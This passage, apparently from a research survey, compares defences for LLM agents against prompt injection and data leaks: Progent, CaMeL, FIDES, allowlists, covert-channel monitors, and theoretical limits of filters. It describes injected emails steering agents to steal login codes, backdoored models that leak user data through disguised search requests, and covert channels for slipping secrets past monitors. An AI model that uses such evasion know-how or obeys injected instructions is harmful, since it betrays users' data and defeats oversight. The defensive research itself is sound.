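Researchers have tested all three on the benchmark from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), it has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (office work, Slack messaging, banking and travel) and 35 attacker goals. Each test case pairs a user task with an attacker goal from the same setting. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's goal. That goal may be a payment rather than a leak, so the success rates below are not leakage rates.

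### Progent: rules for each tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a policy made of rules that allow or forbid a tool under stated conditions on its arguments. Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to summarise the morning's messages, and one of them, from a stranger, tells it to find a login code and pass it on. The policy for this task could be a single rule:

allow read_emails when date = today

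Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. The assistant could read the stranger's message and try to obey it, but Progent would block both the search for the code and the email to the stranger. The assistant would then receive an error message and could carry on with the summary.

A language model writes the policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text. That is enough for a summary, but not if the user says, "Do the tasks in Alice's email." Nobody knows which tools that needs until the agent has opened the email. Progent therefore lets the policy-writing model propose changes as the agent works, and a solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) tests each proposal:

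calls allowed by the new policy ⊆ calls allowed by the old policy

If this holds, the new policy permits nothing that the old one refused, and Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval. A hostile email might cause the policy-writing model to permit sending mail to a stranger as part of the task, but the solver would flag the new permission. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval.

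With OpenAI's GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request for new permissions to imitate a careless user. When they froze the initial policy, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed each policy, none succeeded, although this assumed the reviewer would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed.

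In the AgentDojo tests, Shi and colleagues also let the agent use common read-only tools freely. With this setting, the mail assistant could search for the login code, and Progent would block only the attempt to send it. Anyone who copies the setting has to decide whether fetching a web page counts as read-only, because the agent can leak the code by including it in the URL.

Progent also helped models that already resisted injection. Attack success fell from 6.8% to 0.5% with Claude Sonnet 4, and from 4.8% to 0.3% with MetaSecAlign. These results roughly fit the two-factor formula for risk. Progent let through about 3% of otherwise successful attacks on GPT-4o and 6–7% of those on the other two models. The 6–7% figures are rough because success rates of 0.3% and 0.5% represent only a few test cases.

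Progent's rules don't track where the contents of a message came from. If the user asks the assistant to send the summary to a colleague named Ben, a rule can restrict the recipient to Ben, but the login code could still end up in the message.

### CaMeL: a program written before the agent reads the mail

CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, divides the work between a planning model, which receives the user's request but no outside text, and a reading model, which receives the outside text but has no tools. FIDES also uses this arrangement, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces to a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023.

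The planning model turns the request into a short program. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that these programs use a restricted form of the Python language. For "summarise this morning's messages and send the summary to Ben", the steps would be:

1. Fetch this morning's messages.
2. Have the reading model summarise them.
3. Send the summary to Ben.

A separate program, the interpreter, runs these steps in order. The stranger's message reaches the reading model at step 2 and may distort the summary, but it can't add a second recipient at step 3 or a fourth step that searches for the code.

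The interpreter also tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. The summary gets its tag from the messages it was based on. If the login code arrived that morning in a message meant only for the user, the summary inherits that restriction, and the interpreter checks whether the tag allows Ben to read the summary before it sends anything. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that a network rule permitting outgoing mail couldn't make this distinction.

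Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the injection attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

Other teams have measured a much larger drop in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports running CaMeL's released code on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Progent completed 59 in the same comparison, though at least 20 attacks, or about 3%, got past it. The SecureClaw team had to adapt both systems to fit its test, which may explain part of the gap between 30% and 77%. The choice of model probably matters too, since a weak model writes worse programs. *Can CaMeLs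 Talk?* also found that CaMeL substantially reduced the number of tasks completed, so a loss of seven percentage points looks better than typical.

### FIDES: labels on data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that labels each piece of data in two ways. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the people allowed to read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, FIDES works out the readers of the result by this rule:

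readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose Ann and Carl each send a separate message to Ben and the user. Ann, Ben and the user may read Ann's message, and Carl, Ben and the user may read Carl's, so a summary of both may go only to Ben and the user. Integrity labels combine in a similar way, so the result is untrusted if any part of it is.

Before a message goes out, FIDES makes this check:

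send only if recipients ⊆ readers(message)

Only the user and the service that sent the login code may read it, so FIDES blocks the model from sending it to the stranger. FIDES doesn't need to recognise the stranger's email as an attack. The same check would also stop the model from sending the code to the wrong person by mistake.

The readers check would still let a hostile instruction trigger a message that breaks no confidentiality rule. FIDES therefore has a second check, which permits a consequential action only if the decision to take it rested on trusted data. On its own, this check would stop a mail assistant from taking any consequential action after reading its first untrusted email, because every later decision would rest partly on that email. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text under a name, such as "email 3", and showing the model only the name. The model can pass "email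 3" to another tool without reading it. It can also have an isolated model answer a narrow question about the text, such as whether it contains a meeting request. If the answer can only be yes or no, a hostile email can influence the plan by at most one bit.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o against a single fixed attack, the most effective one against that model in AgentDojo's rankings. They counted 152 successful injections against an undefended agent, 21 against FIDES without its checks, and none against FIDES with the checks on. An ordinary agent with the same checks also had none. The checks therefore provided the security, and hiding the text mainly recovered some of the work lost to them.

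| Setting | Undefended agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking. The simple average over the four settings was 84% without a defence, 42% with checks alone and 50% with FIDES. Travel was the exception to FIDES's advantage over checks alone. Its tasks rarely break the rules, so the checks did not lower the ordinary agent's score, while GPT-4o often mishandled the stored names when using FIDES. Switching to OpenAI's stronger o1 model raised FIDES's score on travel from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, and current ones may well see a smaller drop in completed tasks.

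However, a better model won't recover all of the lost tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, such as paying a bill. FIDES blocks these actions because they would let outside text determine a payment, which is also what an attacker wants. In AgentDojo, the right actions depend on what the agent reads in about 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks, but in only 5% of office tasks. So how much a company would lose by adopting such a system depends heavily on what its employees ask agents to do.

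The security result also depends on the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so the labels matched exactly where hostile text could appear, which a company would have to guess. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. The count of zero also involved some judgement. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that none was a real injection.

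### A hardened prompt against an allowlist

Lan and colleagues also compared prompt-level and network controls against the same attack, using their web-page agent, which ran the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. They ran each condition 30 times.

| Control | Agent tried to send the secret | Secret got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| System prompt with a security warning | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Markers around outside text | 100% | 100% |
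| Warning and markers | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |

The warning cut leaks from 30 runs to 20. Adding the markers lowered the number to 17, but that further drop could easily be chance. The allowlist blocked all 30 attempts.

That contrast is real, but any working allowlist would have got the same perfect score, because Lan and colleagues deliberately chose an attacker's domain that was not on the list. The test shows that the rule ran at the right point and that the model's behaviour couldn't affect it, but not how often an attacker could find a usable domain on the list. The list had only four entries, three of them belonging to the fictional company that ran the agent. Such a short list would prevent most web research, and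 the study didn't measure how much ordinary work the agent could still do.

The last two rows are hard to interpret. A filter on outgoing requests should change how many get through without affecting how many the model attempts, yet the attempts fell to 23.3% and 0%. The paper suggests that the model avoided random-looking text when it was being monitored, but its description of the filter doesn't indicate that the model was told about it. Until someone explains these rates, they are poor evidence that inspecting the content of requests works.

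The comparison did not include a reply filter. The 95% miss rate for reply checks in the main experiment is the share of successful attacks that ended with a harmless-looking reply, not the measured failure rate of a filter.

The main experiment also included attacks that split the secret into four parts and sent each in a separate request. The first request contained recognisable sensitive data in 26% of these runs, compared with 97% when the agent sent everything at once. A filter that looks for a complete password could miss the parts, whereas an allowlist blocks every request to an unlisted domain, whatever it contains. Splitting also made the attack less reliable, since the small model often failed to follow the longer instructions.

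### A leak without an injection

An input filter has even less to detect when the hostile instruction is inside the model. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, studied models with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered by certain words. In their scenario, an attacker publishes a specialised version of an open model and someone installs it as an agent. When the user's question contains the trigger words, the agent looks up what it has stored about the user and puts it into a request that resembles an ordinary search. The request goes to the attacker's server, which is disguised as a documentation source.

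Zhang and Pei trained backdoors into three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The trigger worked more than 94% of the time in every configuration. With triggers of two or more words, the hidden behaviour appeared in response to at most 0.3% of unrelated questions, and the models' scores on a general test of conversation dropped by less than 1%. An owner who tried out such a model would probably not notice the backdoor.

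They then tested defences that inspect the text a search returns. One ranks the results by relevance and keeps the best five. The other two, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, screen those five for hostile content. When the attacker's server returned a normal, relevant answer, it survived the ranking 99.9% of the time, and 99.2% and 98.8% of the time when NeMo Guardrails or LLM Guard was added. When the answer openly asked for more personal details, those last two rates fell to 40.3% and 27.1%. Rewriting the request as a subtle hint raised them to 86.7% and 81.2%.

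These percentages measure how often the attacker's answer reached the model, not how often data leaked. The user's data leaves in the request, before any answer comes back, so blocking the answer cannot prevent that first leak. The defences could at most stop the attacker from steering the conversation towards further disclosures.

Zhang and Pei recommend allowlists for search tools, limits on how much data a request may contain, and a separation between tools that read private memory and tools that use the network, but they leave testing these measures to future work. A check like FIDES's could block stored personal data from being sent to an outside server even if the model were trying to send it. But Costa and colleagues assumed a trustworthy model and did not test this case. An allowlist would fail if the owner had approved the attacker's server as a source of documentation.

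### How hard the attackers tried

Action controls have far better reported results than injection filters, but they were tested against much weaker attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested filters with automated attackers that could revise their text up to 800 times per scenario, while the main results for Progent, CaMeL and FIDES come from attacks written before those systems existed. Narisetty and colleagues warn that fixed attacks had also made the filters look more effective than they were.

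The Progent paper had already reported tests of three adaptive attacks on the policy-writing model, one of them automated, and attack success stayed between about 0.5% and 4.2%. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent again with Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the policy writer. They used the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings and left out travel, where the small model got stuck in long loops. Their adaptive attack was a single handwritten template that presented the hostile action as a routine step the user had already approved.

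| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one overall, probably more because the attack was weak than because Progent was strong. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the politer wording made the agent itself less likely to obey. A real attacker would have noticed this and tried something else. The office tasks add no information, because the model ignored the injections there even without a defence. Three repetitions gave very similar results, but they all used one template on one weak model, so they can't show how other attacks or models would fare.

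In this test, the defence also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% and made the agent use about 15 times as many model calls per task. Shi and colleagues had found almost no loss with GPT-4o, so a small model may be bad at writing policies.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the fairest comparison because it tested ten defences, including filters and action controls, against the same adaptive attacker. The attacker was a language model that wrote an injection and revised it up to six times based on how often it worked. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, it succeeded 52.4% of the time against no defence, 28.0% against the PIGuard filter, 15.4% against the Protect AI filter, and 7.7% against Progent. A fixed attack never succeeded against PIGuard and succeeded 7.2% of the time against Protect AI. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced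 task completion more than any other defence on four of the five models.

The action controls performed best where the filters were weakest, on tasks that left the choice of action to outside text, such as "do everything on my to-do list". Attacks on these tasks got past each of three filters about half the time. An injection in such a list can look like one more item, so a filter has no suspicious wording to detect. Progent kept attack success at or below 11% for every type of task. However, for requests like the to-do list, it often did so by allowing only read-only tools, which also prevents the agent from doing many of the things the user wanted.

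This is good evidence that action controls are harder to beat, but it doesn't close the gap in testing. Six revisions are far fewer than 800, and the attacker didn't know which defence it faced. PIGuard's 28.0% is well below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues reached against it with a different model, so a stronger attacker might do better against Progent too. Ma and several colleagues also designed ROPE, one of the ten defences, though not Progent or CaMeL.

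A more basic limitation is that the attacker could change an injection's wording but not its goal. Rewording is the natural way to beat a filter, which checks the wording, but an attacker facing an action gate would do better to choose a goal that the gate permits. If the mail assistant may write to Ben, the attacker could try to make it send Ben a false invoice, or send him the login code if the attacker can read Ben's inbox. AgentDojo's goals were fixed before these gates existed, and many require an action unrelated to the user's task. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that fix their plan in advance for a similar reason.

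*Bounded Agents* (2026) offers a partial remedy. Its test inserts the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's work, as if the attacker had completely taken over the model. The result then depends only on the gate, so a resistant model can't make a weak gate look strong. This matters with newer models. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, so almost any defence would have looked good. The remedy is partial because the inserted calls still come from AgentDojo's fixed list of goals.

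An attacker can adapt to a network allowlist by finding a destination that is already on it, as PromptArmor did with Claude Cowork. Lan and colleagues chose a domain that ruled this out.

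## What theory says about stopping leaks

Theory can show what a control guarantees against every attack, including those no one thought to try in experiments, as long as the theory's assumptions hold. Computer scientists have studied how untrusted programs leak data since the early 1970s, and much of that work applies to agents. Access rules can stop an agent from openly sending a secret to a stranger, but the agent may still reveal it through a choice between harmless actions. Limiting those choices slows the leak but doesn't stop it. Text filters also have formal limits, whether they read the model's input or its output.

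### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives private data to someone else's program. The customer can restrict which files the program reads, but the program needs some data to do its job and might pass that data to its owner. If the program does its job badly, the customer can point to the bad results, but a leak usually leaves no sign. An agent that has read a hostile email is like Lampson's program, and the attacker is like the program's owner.

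Lampson sorted the ways a program can leak data into three kinds. Storage channels are places, such as files, where the program writes data that its owner later reads. Legitimate channels are messages the owner is supposed to get, such as the bill, whose details can encode data. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. For example, a program can vary how heavily it uses a shared computer, and another program can detect the changes in speed. Even a faint effect is enough, because the sender can use an error-correcting code, though this slows the transmission.

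The simplest remedy is to forbid the program from calling any other program, which Lampson considered quite impractical. He proposed instead that a confined program be allowed to call another only if the customer trusts the other program or the system confines it too. The Copilot Cowork sandbox failed to meet this condition because of its helper service.

Lampson proposed closing the remaining channels by having the customer determine everything the program puts into them. The customer could calculate the bill in advance from published rates, and the operating system could hold the program to a fixed pace, even if that meant slowing it down. He acknowledged that this might take a lot of resources and suggested limiting a covert channel's capacity as a less demanding option. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

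### Secrecy and integrity

Earlier that year, Bell and LaPadula (1973) had published a mathematical model of computer security in *Secure Computer Systems*. The rules now known by their names rank programs and data by secrecy. A program may read data at its own level or below, and write only at its own level or above, so secrets can't move down to people without clearance.

Biba's 1977 model reverses both rules to protect integrity. A program may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself, and may write only to places no more trustworthy than itself. In a milder version, which Narisetty and colleagues apply to agents, the program may read less trustworthy data, but its trust level then drops to match.

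The two sets of rules give different results for the mail assistant if it has the user's clearance and reads a stranger's email before doing anything else.

| Action | Bell-LaPadula (secrecy) | Biba, milder version (integrity) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the stranger's email | Allowed | Allowed, but lowers the assistant's level |
| Read the user's login code | Allowed | Allowed |
| Send the code to the stranger | Refused | Allowed |
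| Delete the user's files | Allowed | Refused |

An injection is first an integrity failure, because untrusted text gains control of a trusted agent, and any leak that follows is a confidentiality failure. Biba's rules allow the assistant to send the code because a message to a stranger doesn't corrupt anything the user relies on. Bell and LaPadula's rules allow it to delete the files because that reveals nothing. A defence can therefore prevent one kind of failure but not the other.

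Applying both sets of rules is safer but very restrictive. Once the assistant has read the stranger's email and the login code, it may write only where every reader has clearance for the code and nobody treats the contents as trustworthy. It could write a private draft marked "untrusted", but hardly any useful email. Under the milder version of Biba's rules, the assistant's level can only fall, so it has to start afresh to regain its permissions. CaMeL and FIDES, which apply both kinds of label, reduce this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work.

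Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, adapted both models to systems of language models and tools. They focused on integrity, which they considered the more practical concern in most settings, especially where injection is a risk. Later defences also cover integrity more fully than confidentiality.

Access rules also don't stop covert channels, which Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* describes as beyond their scope. Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, explains that in a timing channel the sender varies how much of the computer's resources it uses and the receiver looks at a clock. Both actions are permitted, so access rules don't block them.

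### Leaks through harmless choices

Noninterference is a stricter definition of secrecy. It requires that outsiders see exactly the same thing whatever the secret is. For a program with secret input s and public input p, the condition is:

visible(s, p) = visible(s′, p) for every s, s′ and p

Here "visible" means everything an outsider can observe, including the timing of messages. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so for an agent, the two sides must match in their probabilities rather than in a single run.

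A program of two lines can break this condition without ever sending the secret:

```
if the first bit of the secret is 1, fetch the weather page
otherwise, fetch the news page
```

Anyone who can see which page the program fetched learns one bit of the secret, even if both pages are on the allowlist and neither request contains private data. Computer scientists call this an implicit flow. Ayush Paul's attack on Claude's web-fetch tool worked similarly, relying on Claude's choice among links.

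A system that labels only copied data will miss this leak. To catch it, the system must also label the decision and every action that depends on it, including actions the program doesn't take. An analyst can often trace those dependencies in ordinary code, but in a language model, any secret in the context might have influenced any later choice. Narisetty and colleagues point out that software monitoring only the tool calls can't observe that influence. They also report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind in their own system.

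Full noninterference would make most assistants useless. If a user asks the assistant to tell Ben whether Tuesday is free, the answer depends on the user's private calendar. Practical systems therefore need exceptions, and someone has to decide which disclosures the user really wants.

### How much a choice can carry

If an agent can't avoid revealing something, its operator can still limit how much. A choice among N permitted messages carries at most this much information:

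bits per message = log₂ N

With 26 choices, the limit is 4.7 bits per message, so leaking a 128-bit encryption key takes at least 28 messages (128 / 4.7 ≈ 27.2, rounded up). The table shows how the number of messages depends on the number of choices.

| Permitted choices | Bits per message | Messages for a six-digit login code | Messages for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 20 | 128 |
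| 13 | 3.7 | 6 | 35 |
| 26 | 4.7 | 5 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1 | 7 |

Cutting the number of choices does little to slow the theft. If it is halved from 26 to 13, the attacker needs only seven more messages to leak the key, whereas halving the agent's maximum message rate doubles the time the theft takes. With 26 choices, the key takes a little over a day to leak at one message an hour and four weeks at one message a day.

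The benefit of such a delay depends on how long the secret stays valuable. A login code that expires after ten minutes is safe from an attacker who needs five messages and is limited to one an hour. If a company replaces its keys every week, a limit of one message a day keeps most of each key from leaking before it is replaced. But a customer's medical diagnosis doesn't expire, and a single yes-or-no answer may reveal the part that matters.

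The calculation is easy to get wrong, because N has to include everything an observer can distinguish. If the agent can open any of 26 links and choose which minute of an hour to do it in, it has 26 × 60 = 1,560 choices. That raises the limit to 10.6 bits, so sending the key takes only 13 messages. If the agent can write 100 characters of a web address, choosing each from 64 symbols, one request can hold 600 bits, and limiting the rate is almost useless against the theft of a key.

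An attacker also may not need the whole key. Twenty-two messages with 26 choices each can leak up to 103 bits, leaving about 25 million possible keys. A computer could try them all quickly if the attacker has a way to check each guess. The operator also has to count messages across all agents with access to the same key, since a hundred agents could leak it in parallel.

### Formal limits on filtering text

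A filter that reliably recognised leaks would make these limits on messages unnecessary. Glukhov and colleagues argue that no filter that judges text by its meaning can do this perfectly. One of their arguments applies to both input and output filters, because either a prompt or a reply may describe a computer program. Rice's theorem proves that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. They acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory and so doesn't strictly apply to real computers. A filter could also block every program it can't classify, but it would then block many harmless ones.

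Their next argument applies only to output filters. Suppose the model can apply any reversible disguise to its reply, the user can undo the disguise, and the filter has no information about the disguise. Suppose also that a disguised version of a forbidden text counts as forbidden. Any permitted text could then be a forbidden one in disguise, so a consistent filter must block everything or nothing.

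That proof depends on a very capable model and a filter with very little information. Models make mistakes when they transform text, and a general-purpose disguise often produces odd-looking text. The proof also doesn't cover filters that read the prompt along with the reply, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

Glukhov and colleagues also show that an output filter can fail even if it permits only two replies. A user can extract a forbidden text one bit at a time by asking about each bit in a separate conversation. This attack assumes that the model can follow such instructions and that no input filter blocks them. The result agrees with the capacity calculation, since a choice between two replies can carry one bit per message.

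They suggest restricting the model to approved templates, such as a meeting request with blanks for the sender and date. The choice among ten templates would carry at most 3.3 bits, and a date within the next year could add another 8.5. Templates therefore limit leaks only if software also restricts what goes in the blanks. Templates also prevent the model from saying many harmless and useful things.

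Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove limits that depend on computing power. Their main theorem concerns input filters that run much faster than the model and can't inspect its internal workings. It also assumes that innocent prompts vary widely and that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but slow to solve. A standard example asks for:

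r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two large primes. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square a number t times in sequence, while the puzzle's creator can use them to take a shortcut. In the proof, an attacker uses such a puzzle to lock a harmful request and hides it in the apparently random wording of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't tell the prompt from an innocent one.

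The theorem shows that a model with this weakness can exist, not that every model has it. The model in the proof looks for a hidden puzzle in each prompt, solves it and carries out the request. Ball and colleagues concede that this is contrived, but note that a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts also seemed contrived until an attacker used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. Two of their other theorems cover slower, more powerful input filters, but in those, the attacker needs either a secret key shared with the model or a public key associated with it. A model with a deliberate backdoor, like those Zhang and Pei trained, is closer to this setting than an ordinary commercial model is.

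Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on output filters. Given any model, they can construct a second one that has a similar running time and produces harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But they define harm using a hypothetical judge that can solve puzzles too hard for any efficient program. The proof therefore describes data theft poorly, because a thief has to be able to read the stolen data on a real computer.

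They conclude that external filters can't make a model safe. That is reasonable if "safe" means a guarantee against every possible model and attacker. Filters can still be useful, as Anthropic's results with reply filters show. The proofs give no general reason to prefer input filters to output filters, but they do give a reason to prefer controls that don't have to interpret text, such as allowlists.

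### A monitor for hidden data

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) proposes a monitor for messages that go to a permitted destination and contain no recognisable secret, but may still carry hidden data. Metere assumes that an attacker controls what the agent tries to send and knows about the monitor, but hasn't compromised the software that runs it.

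Some ways of hiding data are provably undetectable, so the monitor relies mainly on measures other than detection. It rewrites outgoing text in a standard form, which removes variations that don't affect the meaning. It also estimates how many hidden bits each message could hold and counts them toward a limit for that destination. Once the limit is reached, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. It also alters images and audio unless they have a valid digital signature from an approved source.

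Metere tested the design with 15 methods of hiding data, each with a matching decoder. With every protection on, 14 of them got nothing through. The other, which used images, could still carry up to three bits per image, so a 128-bit key would need at least 43 images.

The default settings are much weaker. They completely blocked five of the nine ways of hiding data in text that the results list individually, but left the other four at full capacity, although the monitor flagged every attempt. The average reduction in capacity was 60.2% across eleven channels.

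Metere chose weaker defaults to avoid false alarms. A block of code, a formatted table or a random-looking identifier can resemble hidden data, and the monitor is designed to overestimate how much hidden data a message could hold. By default, the riskier checks therefore only record what they would have done. An administrator can turn on enforcement after seeing the normal traffic to a destination. The tests measured only attacks, so they don't show how many legitimate messages full enforcement would damage. Full enforcement would also delay some messages, because closing the timing channel requires sending them at a fixed pace. Rounding the sending times instead left about a fifth of that channel open.

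One optional protection uses a language model to rephrase each message. Metere left it out of the measurements because its results vary and it needs a live model. An injection in a message could also manipulate the model. Christodorescu and colleagues object more generally to such checks because a monitor that correctly refuses access 99% of the time still leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit.

The strong results with full enforcement apply only to the methods tested, and an attacker could look for a different one. Rewriting also has to preserve a message's meaning, so it can't remove data that the meaning carries. If the user asks for a restaurant and the agent picks one of 26, that choice can carry up to 4.7 bits however the monitor rewords the recommendation. Metere acknowledges that even an agent with only one permitted message can reveal one bit by either sending it or staying silent.

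## Why attention may have settled on inputs

Attack research clearly focuses more on what agents read than on what they output, but defence research may hardly favour either, and companies often fix leaks by restricting what agents can send out. Any explanation has to account for these differences. Researchers seldom say why they chose a topic, so the evidence for each explanation is mostly indirect.

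### Experiments that need only a prompt

Researchers may study inputs because they are easy to test. Anyone with access to a chatbot can type a hostile prompt and read the reply. Testing whether data leaves an agent takes working tools, accounts with something to steal, a network connection, and a server that records what arrives. If convenience matters, channels that take more equipment to test should get less attention.

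Shahriar and colleagues write that the concentration of attack papers on user queries and system prompts "likely reflects methodological convenience". They suspect that convenience also shapes researchers' assumptions about attackers. Of the threat papers that state the attacker's access, about four in five assume someone who can only query the model or has no access to it, which is also the easiest case to set up. Attacks on memory are harder to study because some common benchmarks reset the agent's context between tasks, so a malicious note can't carry over from one to the next. Researchers who studied memory poisoning had to build their own tests.

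Habit may be another reason. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, calls model robustness "the dominant viewpoint in the community". It traces the approach to earlier work on image classifiers, where there was almost nothing to defend except the model. An agent also has software around it that can refuse an action, but people trained in the older field may still look at the model first. The paper's description of the community rests on its authors' experience. At least two of them also worked on the report by Christodorescu and colleagues, which says much the same, so the two are not independent evidence.

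Convenience can't fully explain the focus on inputs. More than half of the benchmark papers in the survey test tool responses, which requires at least simulated tools, so researchers do build equipment when a question interests them. An egress test can also be run with few resources, since Lan and colleagues ran theirs on a small open model with a four-entry allowlist. Chatbots also came before agents, so researchers have had longer to write papers about prompts.

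### What counts as a good result

Benchmarks might also draw researchers toward input controls, because a lower attack success rate is a publishable result. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that a defence can lower that rate by refusing many harmless actions, and recommends that researchers report task performance alongside the attack success rate.

But this pressure doesn't by itself favour input controls. A gate that blocks every theft also lowers attack success, and Progent, CaMeL and FIDES all earned excellent scores that way. Input controls gain an advantage only if a study stops measuring once the attacker has diverted the agent, before an action gate can act. Many studies report whether the attacker achieved its final goal, so benchmarks are probably a minor cause of the focus on inputs.

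### Old engineering that seldom makes a paper

Allowlists and sandboxes are decades old, so a company that puts one around an agent may have done something very useful but have little new to publish. A new injection detector can be the subject of a paper. If this explains the gap, output controls should get more attention in products than in publications.

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) found public documentation of sandboxing for nine of 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025, of limits on tools and permissions for eight, and of defences against injection for seven. The differences are too small to show that products favour outputs, but this rough test shows no sign of the lean towards inputs that appears in attack papers. Some of the nine sandboxes may restrict files but leave the network open.

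By contrast, Chu describes input cleaning and output filtering as the most widely deployed defences. The output filter checks what a tool returns before the model reads it, so it is also an input-side control. But Chu surveyed papers rather than products, so this is weak evidence about what companies run.

Counting controls by their labels may also understate the work on outputs. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists URL allowlists among its input guardrails because they keep agents away from untrusted pages. But allowlists also control outputs, since they prevent an agent from sending a secret to an unlisted site inside a web address.

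The publication argument is weakest in assuming that sandboxes are in general use. Staufer and colleagues found no documented sandbox for 21 of the 30 agents. The companies behind those agents may have sandboxes but leave them out of their documentation, for the same reason that researchers leave them out of papers, or they may have none.

### Who controls which layer

The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for an agent's security among several parties. One of them provides the harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and passes on its tool calls.

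| Party | What it controls | Controls within its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model and its training | Resistance to injection, safeguards on tool use |
| Harness or tool provider | The agent's loop and its tools | Checks on actions, logging |
| Deployer, often a business customer | The environment, accounts and data | Sandboxes, access limits, egress controls |
| User | The task and the permissions granted | A narrower task, fewer permissions |

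A developer can train its model to resist hostile text, but it can't restrict the network of a customer who runs the agent elsewhere, so its researchers have good reason to work on the part they control. If this explanation is right, egress controls should be common where one company runs the whole agent, and optional or absent where a company sells the parts.

The index broadly supports this. Staufer and colleagues found sandboxing mainly in command-line tools and browser agents. Of 13 platforms for business agents, seven described guardrails that customers could set up but no sandboxing or containment. For example, HubSpot, which makes Breeze, one of these platforms, can't foresee everything its customers will build, and the customers can't inspect the underlying model. Each could reasonably assume that the other had handled output controls.

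Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, fits this explanation less well. Perplexity makes the browser the agent runs in and has published research on resisting injection, yet Staufer and colleagues found no documented sandboxing. Control over the environment evidently isn't enough to make a company restrict it. Limiting a browser to a few sites would also make it much less useful, which suggests that this loss of usefulness matters too.

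### The price of closing exits

People use agents largely because agents can reach other services. Stricter limits on outbound access make more tasks fail, so companies may prefer controls that leave that access open. If so, strict egress controls should appear first in agents that connect to few destinations, and they did. OpenAI's coding agent started with no internet access, while general assistants later got looser rules. HubSpot's Breeze also has a narrow job, working mostly on a company's internal databases, which limits the harm it can do outside them.

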